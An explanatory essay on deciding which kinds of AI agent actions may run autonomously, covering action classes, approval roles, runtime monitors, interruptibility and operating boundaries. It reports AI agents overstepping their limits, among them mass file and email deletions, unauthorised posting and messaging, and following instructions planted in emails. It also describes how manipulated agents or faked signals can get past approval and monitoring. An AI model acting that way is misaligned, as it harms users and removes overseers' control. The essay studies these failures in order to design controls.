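# When a class of AI actions is fit to run autonomously under runtime control

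## Action classes, autonomy and runtime control: the basic terms

AI systems now carry out actions as well as recommend them. They can renew a prescription, isolate an infected computer or change a program already in use, sometimes without anyone approving the individual step beforehand. An organisation that permits this has to decide which kinds of action are suitable for a machine at all. It also has to establish that a particular system can perform them alone, and that monitors and people can stop the system or undo its work while it runs. The vocabulary is not yet settled. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, found that banks, vendors, assessors and regulators each used their own terms. A small example from computer security is enough to define the main terms.

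A company runs a website where customers log in. A single network address sends thousands of failed login attempts within a minute, which usually means that someone is trying stolen passwords. An AI system that guards the network orders the firewall, the device that filters traffic, to block all traffic from that address for one hour, after which the block expires automatically. This stops the attack if the system is right, but if the address is actually the shared connection of a customer's office, a few hundred people cannot log in until the hour ends or someone lifts the block.

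### Actions and action classes

The order to the firewall is an action, meaning one operation on one target at one moment. Security products have common formats for such orders, including the *OpenC2 Language Specification*, which the standards body OASIS published as a draft in 2024. Every OpenC2 command pairs an action, such as "deny", with a target, such as an address. The duration is optional. A one-hour block and a block with no end are therefore both valid commands, but a mistaken block with no end lasts until somebody notices it.

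An *action class* is a kind of action that an AI system can take, defined by its operation, target, limits and effects. For example, refusing traffic from a single outside address for at most sixty minutes is one action class, and refusing traffic from a whole country until further notice is another. "Blocking addresses" is too vague to be an action class because it could describe either.

Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes of actions for financial agents, ordered largely by how reversible their effects are. Reading a case file ranks near the bottom. Blocking a card counts as partially reversible and releasing a wire transfer as irreversible. At the top are actions that expand what the system can do next, such as creating further agents. The one-hour block resembles the card block in that someone can lift it but cannot restore the lost time. Hsu and colleagues also warn that several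 agents together can perform an action that none of them could perform alone, as when one retrieves data, another builds a transaction from it and a third submits it. A company will miss these combined actions if it lists action classes separately for each agent.

### Three questions about one block

Ask three people in the company whether the system "may block addresses" and they could give three different answers, all correct, because the phrase covers three questions:

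- May the company ever delegate this kind of action to an AI system?
- Is this system fit to perform it unattended now?
- May this particular action go ahead?

OASIS assumes that "a decision to act has been made, the act is warranted" and that the sender and receiver have the necessary authority. Its command language does not cover these matters, so a well-formed command is not evidence that any of them has been settled.

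*Ex-ante admissibility* is the judgement, made before deployment, that an organisation may in principle delegate an action class to an AI system. It depends on features of the action, such as how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can reverse it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which sets out a framework for AI in software security, places "blocking a source with automatic expiry" among the actions a machine may take by itself under supervision. Under the framework, people must always decide whether to retrain the model that distinguishes attackers from customers.

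*Fitness for autonomous execution* is the further judgement that this system may now carry out the action class without approval of each action. This judgement depends on the surroundings as well as the action class. Ghanem would let a system isolate a production computer by itself where automatic restoration exists and has been tested; elsewhere a person has to approve each isolation. Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, the system's own record also matters. A system new to a type of task starts as "Unproven" whatever its general ability, and it advances only on evidence from work at lower levels of autonomy. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) applies a similar order to the documents a team writes. The team first justifies using an agent at all, and only then writes the policy that sets the agent's scope, stop conditions and the points at which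 it hands over to a person.

Hsu and colleagues give the judgement of fitness a form that can turn out false. For a deployed system D they write the scope of the claim as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the degree of autonomy, O the operational design domain (a term from automated driving for the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate), A⁺ and A⁻ the action classes the system may and may not perform, and C the controls around it. The claim is that the system works reliably inside that scope. It holds for a limited period, and a new model version, an added tool or wider credentials can end it early. So "fit" describes one installation on a certain date. A vendor's product, taken by itself, is neither fit nor unfit.

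An admissible class and a fit system still leave open whether the block at seven minutes past two this afternoon may go ahead. Perhaps the address belongs to the company's own payment provider. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a formal picture of this decision, the "delegation envelope", which is the set of actions that meet four conditions at once:

Envelope = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

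Here A contains the actions open to the system at that moment, and the conditions on an action a are semantic (σ), evidentiary (ε), procedural (π) and institutional (ι). For the block, the conditions might be that it is what the instruction to stop password attacks meant, that the logs support it, that the system has followed the required steps, and that the company has authorised it. The system acts when an action is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the edge, and either hands the matter over or does nothing when it is outside. Software often has to infer such conditions from text and uncertain evidence, so the paper adds a version in which a more severe action requires higher confidence that all four hold.

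Confusing the questions leads to mistakes. A company that has accepted the action class in principle may enable it for an untested system. Or it may conclude from one mistaken block that no machine should ever block anything, even though a check against a list of partners' addresses would have caught the error.

### The grant

A *grant* is the recorded decision that lets an action class run autonomously, with its scope, owner, conditions and expiry. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table with one row for each security workflow. Each row records how independently the AI may perform each kind of action, which person is accountable for it, and where a person can approve, override or roll it back. It also records what harm remains possible and what reopens the decision, including the row's expiry date.

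For the firewall, a grant might allow the AI to block a single outside address for up to sixty minutes, no more than fifty times a day. It might name the head of security operations as its owner and lapse after six months, or sooner if the model changes. A grant's *boundary conditions* are the circumstances in which it holds, and the action is not allowed to run outside them.

Zeltser distinguishes an agent's authority, which is what it may do, from its autonomy, which is how independently it may do it. An agent that removes phishing messages can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. The company can give it authority to do both but autonomy only for reading. Many organisations have no record of such decisions. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, which Zeltser cites, 41% of organisations reported using generative AI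 for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% described informal use with no policy.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most descriptions of autonomy start from the person's role. With a person *in the loop*, the system proposes blocking an address and waits for an analyst to approve it. With a person *on the loop*, the system blocks the address at once while an analyst supervises and can intervene. With people *out of the loop*, the system blocks the address without anyone taking part, and people learn of it later or not at all. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, draws the crucial line between the first two, because a supervisor on the loop can override the system, whereas approval in the loop is part of the decision itself. The infrastructure examples below come from that paper and the security examples from Ghanem.

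| Position of the person | The one-hour block | Infrastructure example | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Waits for approval | Restoring service after a failure | Merging AI-written code that affects authentication |
| On the loop | Starts at once; an analyst can lift it | Predictive maintenance | Blocking a source with automatic expiry |
| Out of the loop | Starts and ends with nobody involved | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds | Removing duplicate alerts |

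The way a system is used can drift from these labels, so Hsu and colleagues classify it by its approval log as well as its settings. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the system no longer counts as one in which a person approves each action, even if its settings still require a click.

Being on the loop also helps little unless the action lasts long enough to interrupt. The firewall acts before an analyst has finished reading the alert, so nobody can prevent the block from starting. But the block lasts an hour, and an analyst who notices the error after five minutes can lift it and restore the customer's access for the other fifty-five. A supervisor who sees an irreversible payment go out can no longer override it, and so is out of the loop for that payment, whatever their job title.

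People who aren't involved in an individual action can still set the terms on which it runs. Ghanem distinguishes three roles: the operator approves or performs individual actions, the supervisor monitors them and can halt them, and the accountable owner sets policy on which actions may run alone and answers for the outcome even under full autonomy. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a similar role, the "human-in-command", who sets goals, limits and the thresholds for calling in a person.

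### Control while the system runs

*Runtime control* means observing a system, deciding and intervening while it operates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) takes the word "control" from engineering, where it means regulating a running system so that it behaves as desired despite disturbances. A *runtime monitor* is a component that observes the system and checks whether a stated condition still holds. In the firewall case, it counts the day's blocks and compares the number with the limit in the grant. Once the system reaches the limit, the controls hold the next block and call an analyst.

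Before release, the company can replay last month's traffic and count the innocent addresses that the system would have blocked, but this test does not cover a payment provider that joins next week. The system may also change. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents retain information across sessions and take in outside material, so an agent may no longer behave as it did when somebody approved it. They conclude that approval cannot be a one-time event. A later audit can uncover every wrong block, but only after customers have been blocked for an hour.

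Runtime control applies when an action is about to take effect or its effects are still running. Monitors make errors, and attackers can deceive them. Bengio and colleagues also require *interruptibility*, meaning that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. The button that lifts the block must work even when the AI system has failed or an intruder controls it.

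### Why the question is pressing in 2026

If the block came up twice a day, an analyst could approve it by hand. Agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, make this hard to sustain, because the more steps an agent takes by itself, the more actions somebody would have to approve. Bengio and colleagues report that releases of agents accelerated sharply in 2025 and that the agents' autonomy rose in parallel. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

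Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence of what happens when people approve such actions one by one. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request containing a plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89% of them. Testers stopped about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests.

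Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not guarding their own projects, so 13.6% may underestimate developers whose own work is at stake. The decline over a session is consistent with older automation research, cited by Hsu and colleagues, in which people supervising a competent machine become slow and disengaged. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some rejections may be matters of taste, but they suggest that people review more carefully when decisions are fewer and larger.

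Ghanem argues that when a security decision cannot wait for review, an accountable person must authorise a bounded set of reversible actions in advance, and the machine then acts within that set.

The Singapore Consensus treats this as a matter of human oversight. As chains of action grow longer and more complex, people cannot approve each step, so they should decide at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Under *graduated autonomy*, an organisation can relax its approval requirements where agents demonstrate reliability, so that wider autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Autonomy can also be reduced, as in an Amazon Web Services scheme cited by Bengio and colleagues, in which systems automatically reduce their own autonomy after a security event. Whoever wants to remove an approval must show that the agent is reliable,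 but the principle does not specify how much reliability is enough. Bengio and colleagues describe their findings on agents as exploratory.

The conditions relevant to a grant include its boundaries and the monitoring that detects when the system has left them. *Gates* are checks that must pass before an action takes effect, and *escalation* hands a decision from the AI system to a person with the authority to make it. Recovery includes the *safe state*, a condition the system can enter and hold at acceptable risk when it is not allowed to continue, and *rollback*, which undoes an action's effects and restores the earlier state. The conditions also include evidence that these arrangements work and the *assurance case*, the structured argument that links that evidence to the arrangements.

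## Why permission in principle is not enough

Ex-ante admissibility needs criteria, or each department will settle it by instinct. Ghanem rates an action on five properties:

- *Consequence*: how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- *Reversibility*: whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- *Time-criticality*: whether the decision has to come before a competent person could finish reviewing it.
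- *Verifiability*: whether a check independent of the acting model can tell if the action is right. A second model that shares the first one's blind spots does not count.
- *Adversarial exposure*: whether an attacker can shape the information behind the action, or whether the action alters the defences themselves, such as detection thresholds.

Reversibility matters most, because it "converts an error into a cost". Together the ratings set the highest of five levels of autonomy that the action may have. At level 0 a person does the work. The other four levels have conditions:

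| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 4: full autonomy, people out of the loop | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, a strong independent check and low exposure to attackers |
| 3: bounded autonomy, a person on the loop | Easy to undo or strongly verifiable, with no time for review; or all but one of the level 4 conditions |
| 2: a person approves each action | High consequence or hard to undo, with time for an informed review |
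| 1: the machine only advises | No good independent check, and high consequence or high exposure |

Some decisions stay with people regardless of the ratings, including changing a machine's limits, disabling a control, and accepting the remaining risk.

### Three actions under the rule

Blocking an address with automatic expiry reaches level 3 because the expiry undoes the block and the password attack moves faster than an analyst can read. It falls short of level 4 because attackers choose the addresses they attack from and can provoke a block on one that customers share. The rows of the table can overlap, however, and Ghanem does not rank them. The block would also meet the conditions for level 1 if the company had no independent way to tell an attack from ordinary traffic, such as a plain count of failed logins. A model's impression that traffic looks odd would not qualify as an independent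 check.

Isolating a production host, a computer that runs a live service, interrupts the service as well as the intruder. As the previous section mentioned, isolation is level 3 if automatic restoration has been tested and level 2 if it has not. If restoration is untested, the host may be sending out stolen data with no time to ask for approval. Ghanem's answer is that the machine cannot take an action outside its pre-authorised limits, even when the action cannot wait. The company then takes the loss, which it could have avoided by preparing the restoration earlier.

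Changing authentication code, which decides who can log in, reaches only level 2, because a mistake could open every account and there is usually time for a proper review. The reviewer has to form a view before seeing the machine's reasons. Reversing the change, which a programmer can do in a minute, doesn't remove an intruder who got in beforehand.

The accountable owner sets and records the thresholds for "high" and "low," so two companies can both follow the rule and reach different levels for the same action.

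### A class precise enough to judge

These ratings mean little until someone specifies exactly what the action is. In a factory, for example, controllers may be fifteen years old, an aggressive network scan can disrupt them, and blocking a suspicious data flow may stop production. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore proposes writing a catalogue of safe actions for such plants before deployment. For each action, the catalogue lists the equipment affected, the security benefit, the side effect on operations, the approval required, the maximum duration, how to roll the action back and what to record for audit.

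"Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" qualifies as an entry because it names one device and a time limit, and passive logging only records traffic that passes anyway. "Block suspicious traffic" is too vague, since it could mean dropping one stray connection from an office laptop or cutting the link between a controller and the machine it runs, and no single rating could cover both. It becomes acceptable only when someone specifies the protocol, the endpoints, the duration and the approval path.

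Even a good entry isn't enough to let the action run. Ghanem puts a separate "safety shield" between the plant and the learning system that proposes actions, and the shield checks each proposal against the plant's current state. Restricting the commands that change a controller's settings may usually be a sensible defence, but the shield blocks that restriction during a safety-critical recovery, when operators need those commands.

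### The argument in four steps

The factory example follows a general pattern:

1. Admissibility judges a kind of action under assumed circumstances.
2. Whether a particular action of that kind does harm depends on the circumstances when it runs.
3. Nobody can know all of those circumstances beforehand.
4. So an admissible class can contain both acceptable and unacceptable actions, and something besides admissibility has to tell them apart.

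The assumptions in the first step are easy to miss. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. The agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it compressed the mail to fit its working memory, and it began deleting emails. The weeks of testing were evidence only of how the agent behaved with a small inbox.

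Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give the example of deleting an email, which is appropriate or not depending on what the message contains, whether the goal is to clear out rubbish or destroy something sensitive, and whether the account is private or belongs to an employer. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, formally define an action *a* as overstepping when the authority it exercises, auth(*a*), is not contained in the authority the user granted, *A* (auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*). An order to delete a user account looks the same whether or not anyone authorised it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) therefore proposes four questions for every step: who issued the command, whether the overall task has approval, whether this action serves the task, and whether information stays where it belongs.

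The third step covers two kinds of ignorance. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays the account, which the developer has since removed. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, but a directory link in that copy led to the real files. The developer is the only source for the story. If it is accurate, the link existed before the work began, and a careful check would have found it.

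Other facts arise only between the check and the action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives the examples of an authority revoking a licence, a newer software build replacing an older one and researchers identifying a new drug interaction. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, add that the action itself can change after approval, so that the approval covers an earlier version of it. Hidden links are a reason to prepare better, but even careful preparation cannot catch these later changes, so a check close to execution is still needed.

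Some classes may need only simple controls. Removing duplicate security alerts would be disastrous in hardly any circumstances, and Ghanem allows it full autonomy, with an audit to check whether the ranking of alerts drifts. How much a class needs beyond permission in principle depends on how widely its actions can differ.

### Could finer classes do the work?

If "blocking an address" mixes good blocks with bad ones, the company could split it into one class for addresses on the list of business partners and another for all the rest. It could keep splitting until every class contained only acceptable or only unacceptable actions, and admissibility would then suffice. Some systems do much of this splitting. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) sets separate rules for the same function according to the user intents that its developers predict.

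*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, with a new policy for every task. Before the agent starts, a language model writes the policy from only the user's request and the tool documentation. Suppose the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week. A list of permitted tools would let the agent read transactions and send any sum to anyone. The Sapien policy requires the agent to read the transactions first, and then allows a payment only if the recipient appears there as a sender and the amount appears there too. On two benchmarks, agents completed almost as many tasks with these policies as without restrictions. Even assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on the other, which has longer tasks.

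This is good evidence for drawing classes finely, but the refund policy works by looking up the transactions while the agent runs. Suppose that whether an action is acceptable depends on facts *k*, known when the company draws its classes, and facts *u*, which emerge only at execution. However finely the company splits classes using *k*, two actions with the same *k* and different *u* stay in the same class. A class definition can mention *u*, as in "refund only someone who paid last week", but then something has to check last week's payments before the money moves, so the definition adds a further runtime condition.

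The splitting is also never quite complete. Tiffany and colleagues concede that generally no policy admits only appropriate behaviour, because some of what matters, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, is hard to capture in exact rules. A vague request also produces a broad policy. If two people called Bob have written, for example, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either.

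How narrowly to define a class is therefore a practical question. Coarse rules can be too strict or too loose, as Tsai and Bagdasarian found in a small test with 20 office tasks. The agent completed no tasks under a fixed rule against all changes. Under a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, but it also forwarded confidential emails by following instructions in a planted message. With a policy written for each task, it completed 12.0 on average and forwarded the emails only when the user had asked it to carry out urgent requests found in email. The test was preliminary and used only one model, which has since been superseded.

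Classes can also be too narrow. If the company divides 500 past blocks among 50 classes, each has about ten cases, too few to estimate a rare error. The tools also limit how precisely a class can be defined. An order that names a recipient and an amount is easy to constrain, while an order to run an arbitrary program could do almost anything. A class is worth splitting when a fact that somebody can state and check separates the acceptable actions from the others. If that fact is available beforehand, it belongs in the definition of the class. Otherwise, it belongs in a check at execution.

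### Could a person approve every action?

A person who approves an action just before it runs can see the circumstances that the original judgement had to assume. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) grants that someone who sees everything the agent has done so far can exercise judgement that no written policy can replicate. On this view, a competent analyst is enough, and the company needs no further conditions.

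An action still needs runtime controls when an analyst has to approve it. Somebody has to decide which facts the analyst sees, and an analyst who sees only an address and an approval button knows no more than the people who judged the class. The facts can also change after the analyst approves. Kaptein and colleagues add that the steps leading up to the request may already contain a violation, and that a manipulated agent can reach the approval point through a series of innocent-looking steps. They treat approval as one step that a control system can call for, and the system needs rules for when to call for it and what the approval permits.

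Requiring human approval for every action also gives up autonomy. This is sometimes right, and Ghanem requires it for authentication code. But if a password attack will be over before the analyst has read the alert, requiring approval means not responding to the attack. Reviewers are also known to become less reliable when they face a long queue of requests, but the objection would fail even if they never tired.

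### Could a capable model judge for itself?

Companies don't check every decision an experienced employee makes. They expect the employee to notice when a situation is unusual, and to stop and ask. A sufficiently capable model might do the same, and it could weigh circumstances that no one writing the rules anticipated.

Li and Zhao reply that the model cannot know what authority a user has granted, because that isn't in the text it reads. They also describe a model trained to reject planted instructions that deleted a user account in 78% of attacks presented as a routine test, while the same model without this training refused. They conclude that training cannot make actions safe, which is too strong. A company can write the limits of the grant into the model's instructions, and Yue's agent had received her limits in plain words. It matters more whether models keep to the limits they have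 received.

So far, agents do not reliably stay within their permission. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases, in which an agent can finish the job either within its permission or beyond it. In one case, an agent had permission to consult a developers' forum about an error, but it also posted there under the user's name and published sensitive code in doing so. Four models in three software frameworks overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). SmarterArticles reports that the rate of overstepping did not correlate with task success across the 24 configurations.

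The tasks contain deliberate temptations, so one in five is not the rate to expect in ordinary work, and later models may do better. But the lack of correlation between competence and restraint counts against the hope that more competent models will automatically be more restrained. *DelegationBench* (2026) suggests that models ask for permission less often when acting than their own judgements about the same kind of question would imply, so a model may go ahead without asking even where it would judge that it should ask.

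Even a future model that never overstepped would block the new payment provider if nobody had updated the partner list it reads. The company would also need evidence that the model was this good in this environment before relying on it. Better models help by leaving fewer errors for other controls to catch, but they do not supply missing facts such as a current partner list.

### Harmless steps, harmful sequence

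Reading a customer record and emailing someone outside the company are both routine in a sales department. An agent that reads a record and then sends such an email may have leaked the record. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes this as a prohibited outcome that no single permission forbids. A review that considers one class of actions at a time will correctly approve both actions.

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they take effect, deals with the problem by keeping a record of the session. After each action the record grows by the action, its output and signals derived from them, such as the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. The system then judges the next action together with this record. Errico distinguishes four categories that need special treatment:

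| Category | Starting rule | What the session shows | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Block | Irrelevant | Deny | Deleting the production database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | A conflict with what the user asked for | Deny | Emailing an outsider after reading customer data |
| Context-dependent allow | Block | A clear match with the request | Allow, or ask a person | Deleting test records that the user wanted cleared |
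| Context-dependent defer | Either | Too little information, or conflicting signals | Suspend | Changing credentials outside the maintenance window |

Only forbidden actions can be classified permanently. An email to a partner company can fall under the ordinary "allow" rule in one session and under "context-dependent deny" in the next, even with the same wording and recipient. A class of actions can therefore be permitted in principle and still include an action that is unacceptable in its context.

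The company should list the best-known dangerous sequences in advance. Errico, for example, gives a rule that blocks external email once the agent has read personal data. Applied rigidly, this rule would also stop a clerk's assistant from sending a customer a requested copy of their own record. No list would be complete, because agents choose their steps as they go and there are far too many possible sequences. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank where one agent advises on a pending deal and passes a task to another that trades. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they breach the barrier that should keep deal information away from trading. Detecting the breach requires a record that covers both agents. Judging whether an action fits the original request is harder still. AARM requires a system to do this but doesn't show how often its judgement will be right.

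### Undone on the system, not in the world

Ghanem's rule relies heavily on reversibility, which depends on whether an action's effects can be undone, not just on whether the software has an undo function. If an agent emails a client the confidential terms offered to a competitor, recalling the message after the client has read it may remove it from the inbox but does not undo the disclosure. Errico therefore lists sent email and financial transfers as irreversible, and counts a deletion as reversible when the system keeps a recoverable copy. A third group, cascading effects, triggers changes in connected systems. For example, an order may be easy to cancel before the supplier's lorry leaves, but much harder afterwards.

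Agents do send such messages unasked. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports results from email tasks in which assistants could contact people without permission. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 22 of 56 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 of 54, and Fo, apparently built by the paper's authors, in 3 of 57.

Two actions that look identical can also differ in reversibility. Cross reports that when Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November 2026, the files were recovered only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them. The same deletion in a folder without such copies would have been permanent. A rating of "reversible" therefore depends on circumstances and can be wrong when the action runs.

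A message's rating should depend on what the recipient can do once it arrives. A mistaken meeting reminder to a colleague does little harm, because a second message can correct it. A disclosure, an accusation or an acceptance of a contract takes effect as soon as it is read. A company can let the system draft all of these alone, since a draft does no harm until it is sent, and treat sending them as a separate action class with less autonomy.

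## Boundary conditions: stating where and when the action may run

Every rating of an action class assumes certain circumstances. A grant's boundary conditions are those circumstances, written down so that somebody can check them. The practice is best established in automated driving. A developer of driverless cars states the operational design domain (ODD) in which the car may drive itself, such as city streets in dry weather below a certain speed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the automation has to disengage outside this domain. The car therefore needs a dependable way to detect which conditions it is in. If the domain excludes heavy rain, for example, the car must be able to tell heavy rain from light.

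The developer of an automated car defines its operational design domain (ODD), but someone else may choose where the car drives. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) therefore separates the ODD, which describes the design intent, from the *target operating domain*, which describes the actual deployment, including its location. The two may not match, and the same can happen in computer security. If a vendor designs a firewall agent for companies with a current list of business partners, a company that deploys it with a year-old list is using it outside its design from the first day.

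### A boundary for cyber defence

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, transfer the ODD to AI agents that defend computer networks. They define a Security ODD as a subset of all the combinations of four things:

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A contains the classes of asset, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the defensive responses. One combination might be a test laptop, supervised working hours, internal data and isolation from the network. Five classes of asset, four time windows, three levels of sensitivity and six responses give 360 combinations, and the company decides in which of them the agent may act alone. For example, the company could let the agent isolate a test laptop at any hour but a payroll server only while staff are on duty, a rule that separate lists of permitted assets and hours could not express.

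Kang and colleagues give an example of a boundary that a security team might declare:

| Dimension | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines, sandboxed identities | Production access roles, customer-facing services | Outside, two people must approve isolation or revocation |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved low-change windows | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change-freeze windows | The agent only proposes actions if information about changes is missing or stale |
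| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets | Sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit prior authorisation |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one host | Revoke credentials across a whole customer organisation, change policy across several | A forbidden response costs the deployment its recognised due-care status |

Suppose the agent finds malware on a test laptop on an ordinary afternoon. All four values are inside the boundary, so it isolates the laptop. If it finds the same malware on a server that customers use, the asset is outside the boundary and two people have to approve the isolation. One value outside the boundary is enough to require approval, however strong the other three are.

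A fixed table can be too rigid in an emergency, so Kang and colleagues add a condition on context, written Φ(ω, c), where ω is a combination and c is what the system can observe about the incident. For example, a severe ransomware alarm and a fresh attestation (recent proof of a system's state) may together temporarily permit the agent to isolate a production server. An intruder who can fake both signals could then make the agent isolate production servers, so facts that widen a boundary need better protection than facts that narrow it.

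### The migration that looked like ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and often renames them. In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent sees mass renaming on a critical application server. It cuts the server off from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes an account that the software uses. But the renaming was part of a bulk migration that the company had approved, and the agent has interrupted a service for customers.

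The declared boundary left out the migration window. In the authors' audit of the scenario, the logs, the human override and the rollback all pass and only the boundary fails, but the customers still lose their service. The main responsibility falls on the company that deployed the agent, because it did not connect the agent to its record of planned changes. Kang and colleagues propose three repairs:

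- The agent only proposes actions whenever information about planned changes is missing.
- It needs two independent signs of ransomware before it contains a machine.
- It loses its autonomy after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical asset.

Kang and colleagues place the isolation outside the boundary, but it was arguably inside if nobody had written migration windows into the boundary. Their verdict makes sense only if missing information about changes counts as a reason not to act. They also treat the account freeze inconsistently. Here they assess it under the rules for easily reversible actions, but elsewhere they give freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. The scenario is a thought experiment and does not measure how often deployed agents make this mistake. It does identify a simple precaution, which is to give the agent the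 information about migrations that the company already has from approving them.

### Confidence that rises with severity

A system can look up whether a migration is under way, but it usually needs judgement to tell whether an action is what the user meant. The delegation envelope, introduced earlier, allows for this uncertainty. *Toward a Science of Intent* illustrates the envelope with a request to rebook a trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. The agent may reserve a fare by itself if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same, the new fare is at most $200 higher, and the agent's information about available seats is less than 15 minutes old. It asks about a fare increase close to the cap and escalates any international change.

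In the probabilistic version, an action *a* is inside the envelope if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

The left side is the probability that the action meets all four conditions (meaning, evidence, procedure and authority). R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The paper leaves the thresholds open. One way to set them is to compare the benefit *b* of acting correctly without asking with the harm *h* of acting wrongly. If *p* is the probability that all the conditions hold, acting is worthwhile when

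p × b ≥ (1 − p) × h, and therefore when p ≥ h / (h + b)

Suppose acting without asking saves $10 of an employee's time. If a mistaken reservation costs $10 to sort out, the threshold is 10/20, or 50%. If the company also lets the agent buy non-refundable domestic tickets, and a mistaken purchase costs $190, the threshold for buying is 190/200, or 95%.

The agent is 99% confident that it has understood the request, 98% confident in its evidence, 99% in the procedure and 97% in its authority. If the possible errors are independent, the probability that all four conditions hold is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 93%. Each figure is above the 95% required to buy the ticket, but the joint probability is below it, so the agent may reserve the fare but has to ask before buying. If the errors tend to occur together, the joint probability could be as high as 97%, and the agent could buy the ticket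 without asking. A company that does not know how the errors are related should use the lowest possible joint probability, which here is also 93%.

The calculation depends on accurate confidence estimates, which *Toward a Science of Intent* acknowledges can be badly calibrated or gamed. If the agent is right in only 80% of the cases in which it reports 95% confidence, the threshold will let through more errors than intended. A single joint probability also allows strong confidence about the meaning of a request to partly make up for doubtful authority, which it should not. The $200 cap is better as a fixed limit because anyone can check it by comparing two numbers, while probabilities are useful for conditions that nobody can simply look up.

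Rewording the rules can also move the boundary, even when their meaning stays the same. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes measuring how much the set of permitted actions changes under such rewording. If two wordings each permit 40 actions and 30 of these are the same, they agree on 30 of the 50 actions that either permits, which gives a stability of 0.6. A company would then have two different boundaries and would not know which one its agent will follow.

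### What makes a boundary usable

A boundary is useful only if the agent can check it at the moment of execution. An agent can check "Isolate servers only when the change calendar shows no work on them today", but not "Isolate servers only when nothing unusual is going on", because no instrument measures "unusual". *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives a checkable boundary from data. It represents the operational design domain (ODD) with kernels, functions that measure how similar two cases are. The same representation can then serve as a monitor that warns before the system leaves its domain. But it covers only recorded variables, so the agent would not have learned about migrations from a dataset that left them out.

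When the calendar is unavailable, the system can't tell whether the condition is true, so the boundary has to specify what happens when the condition is unknown. If unknown counts as true, every broken data feed silently enlarges the agent's autonomy, as it did during the migration. The system must therefore treat an action as outside the boundary when the information it depends on is missing or stale. In the travel example, seat data count as stale after 15 minutes.

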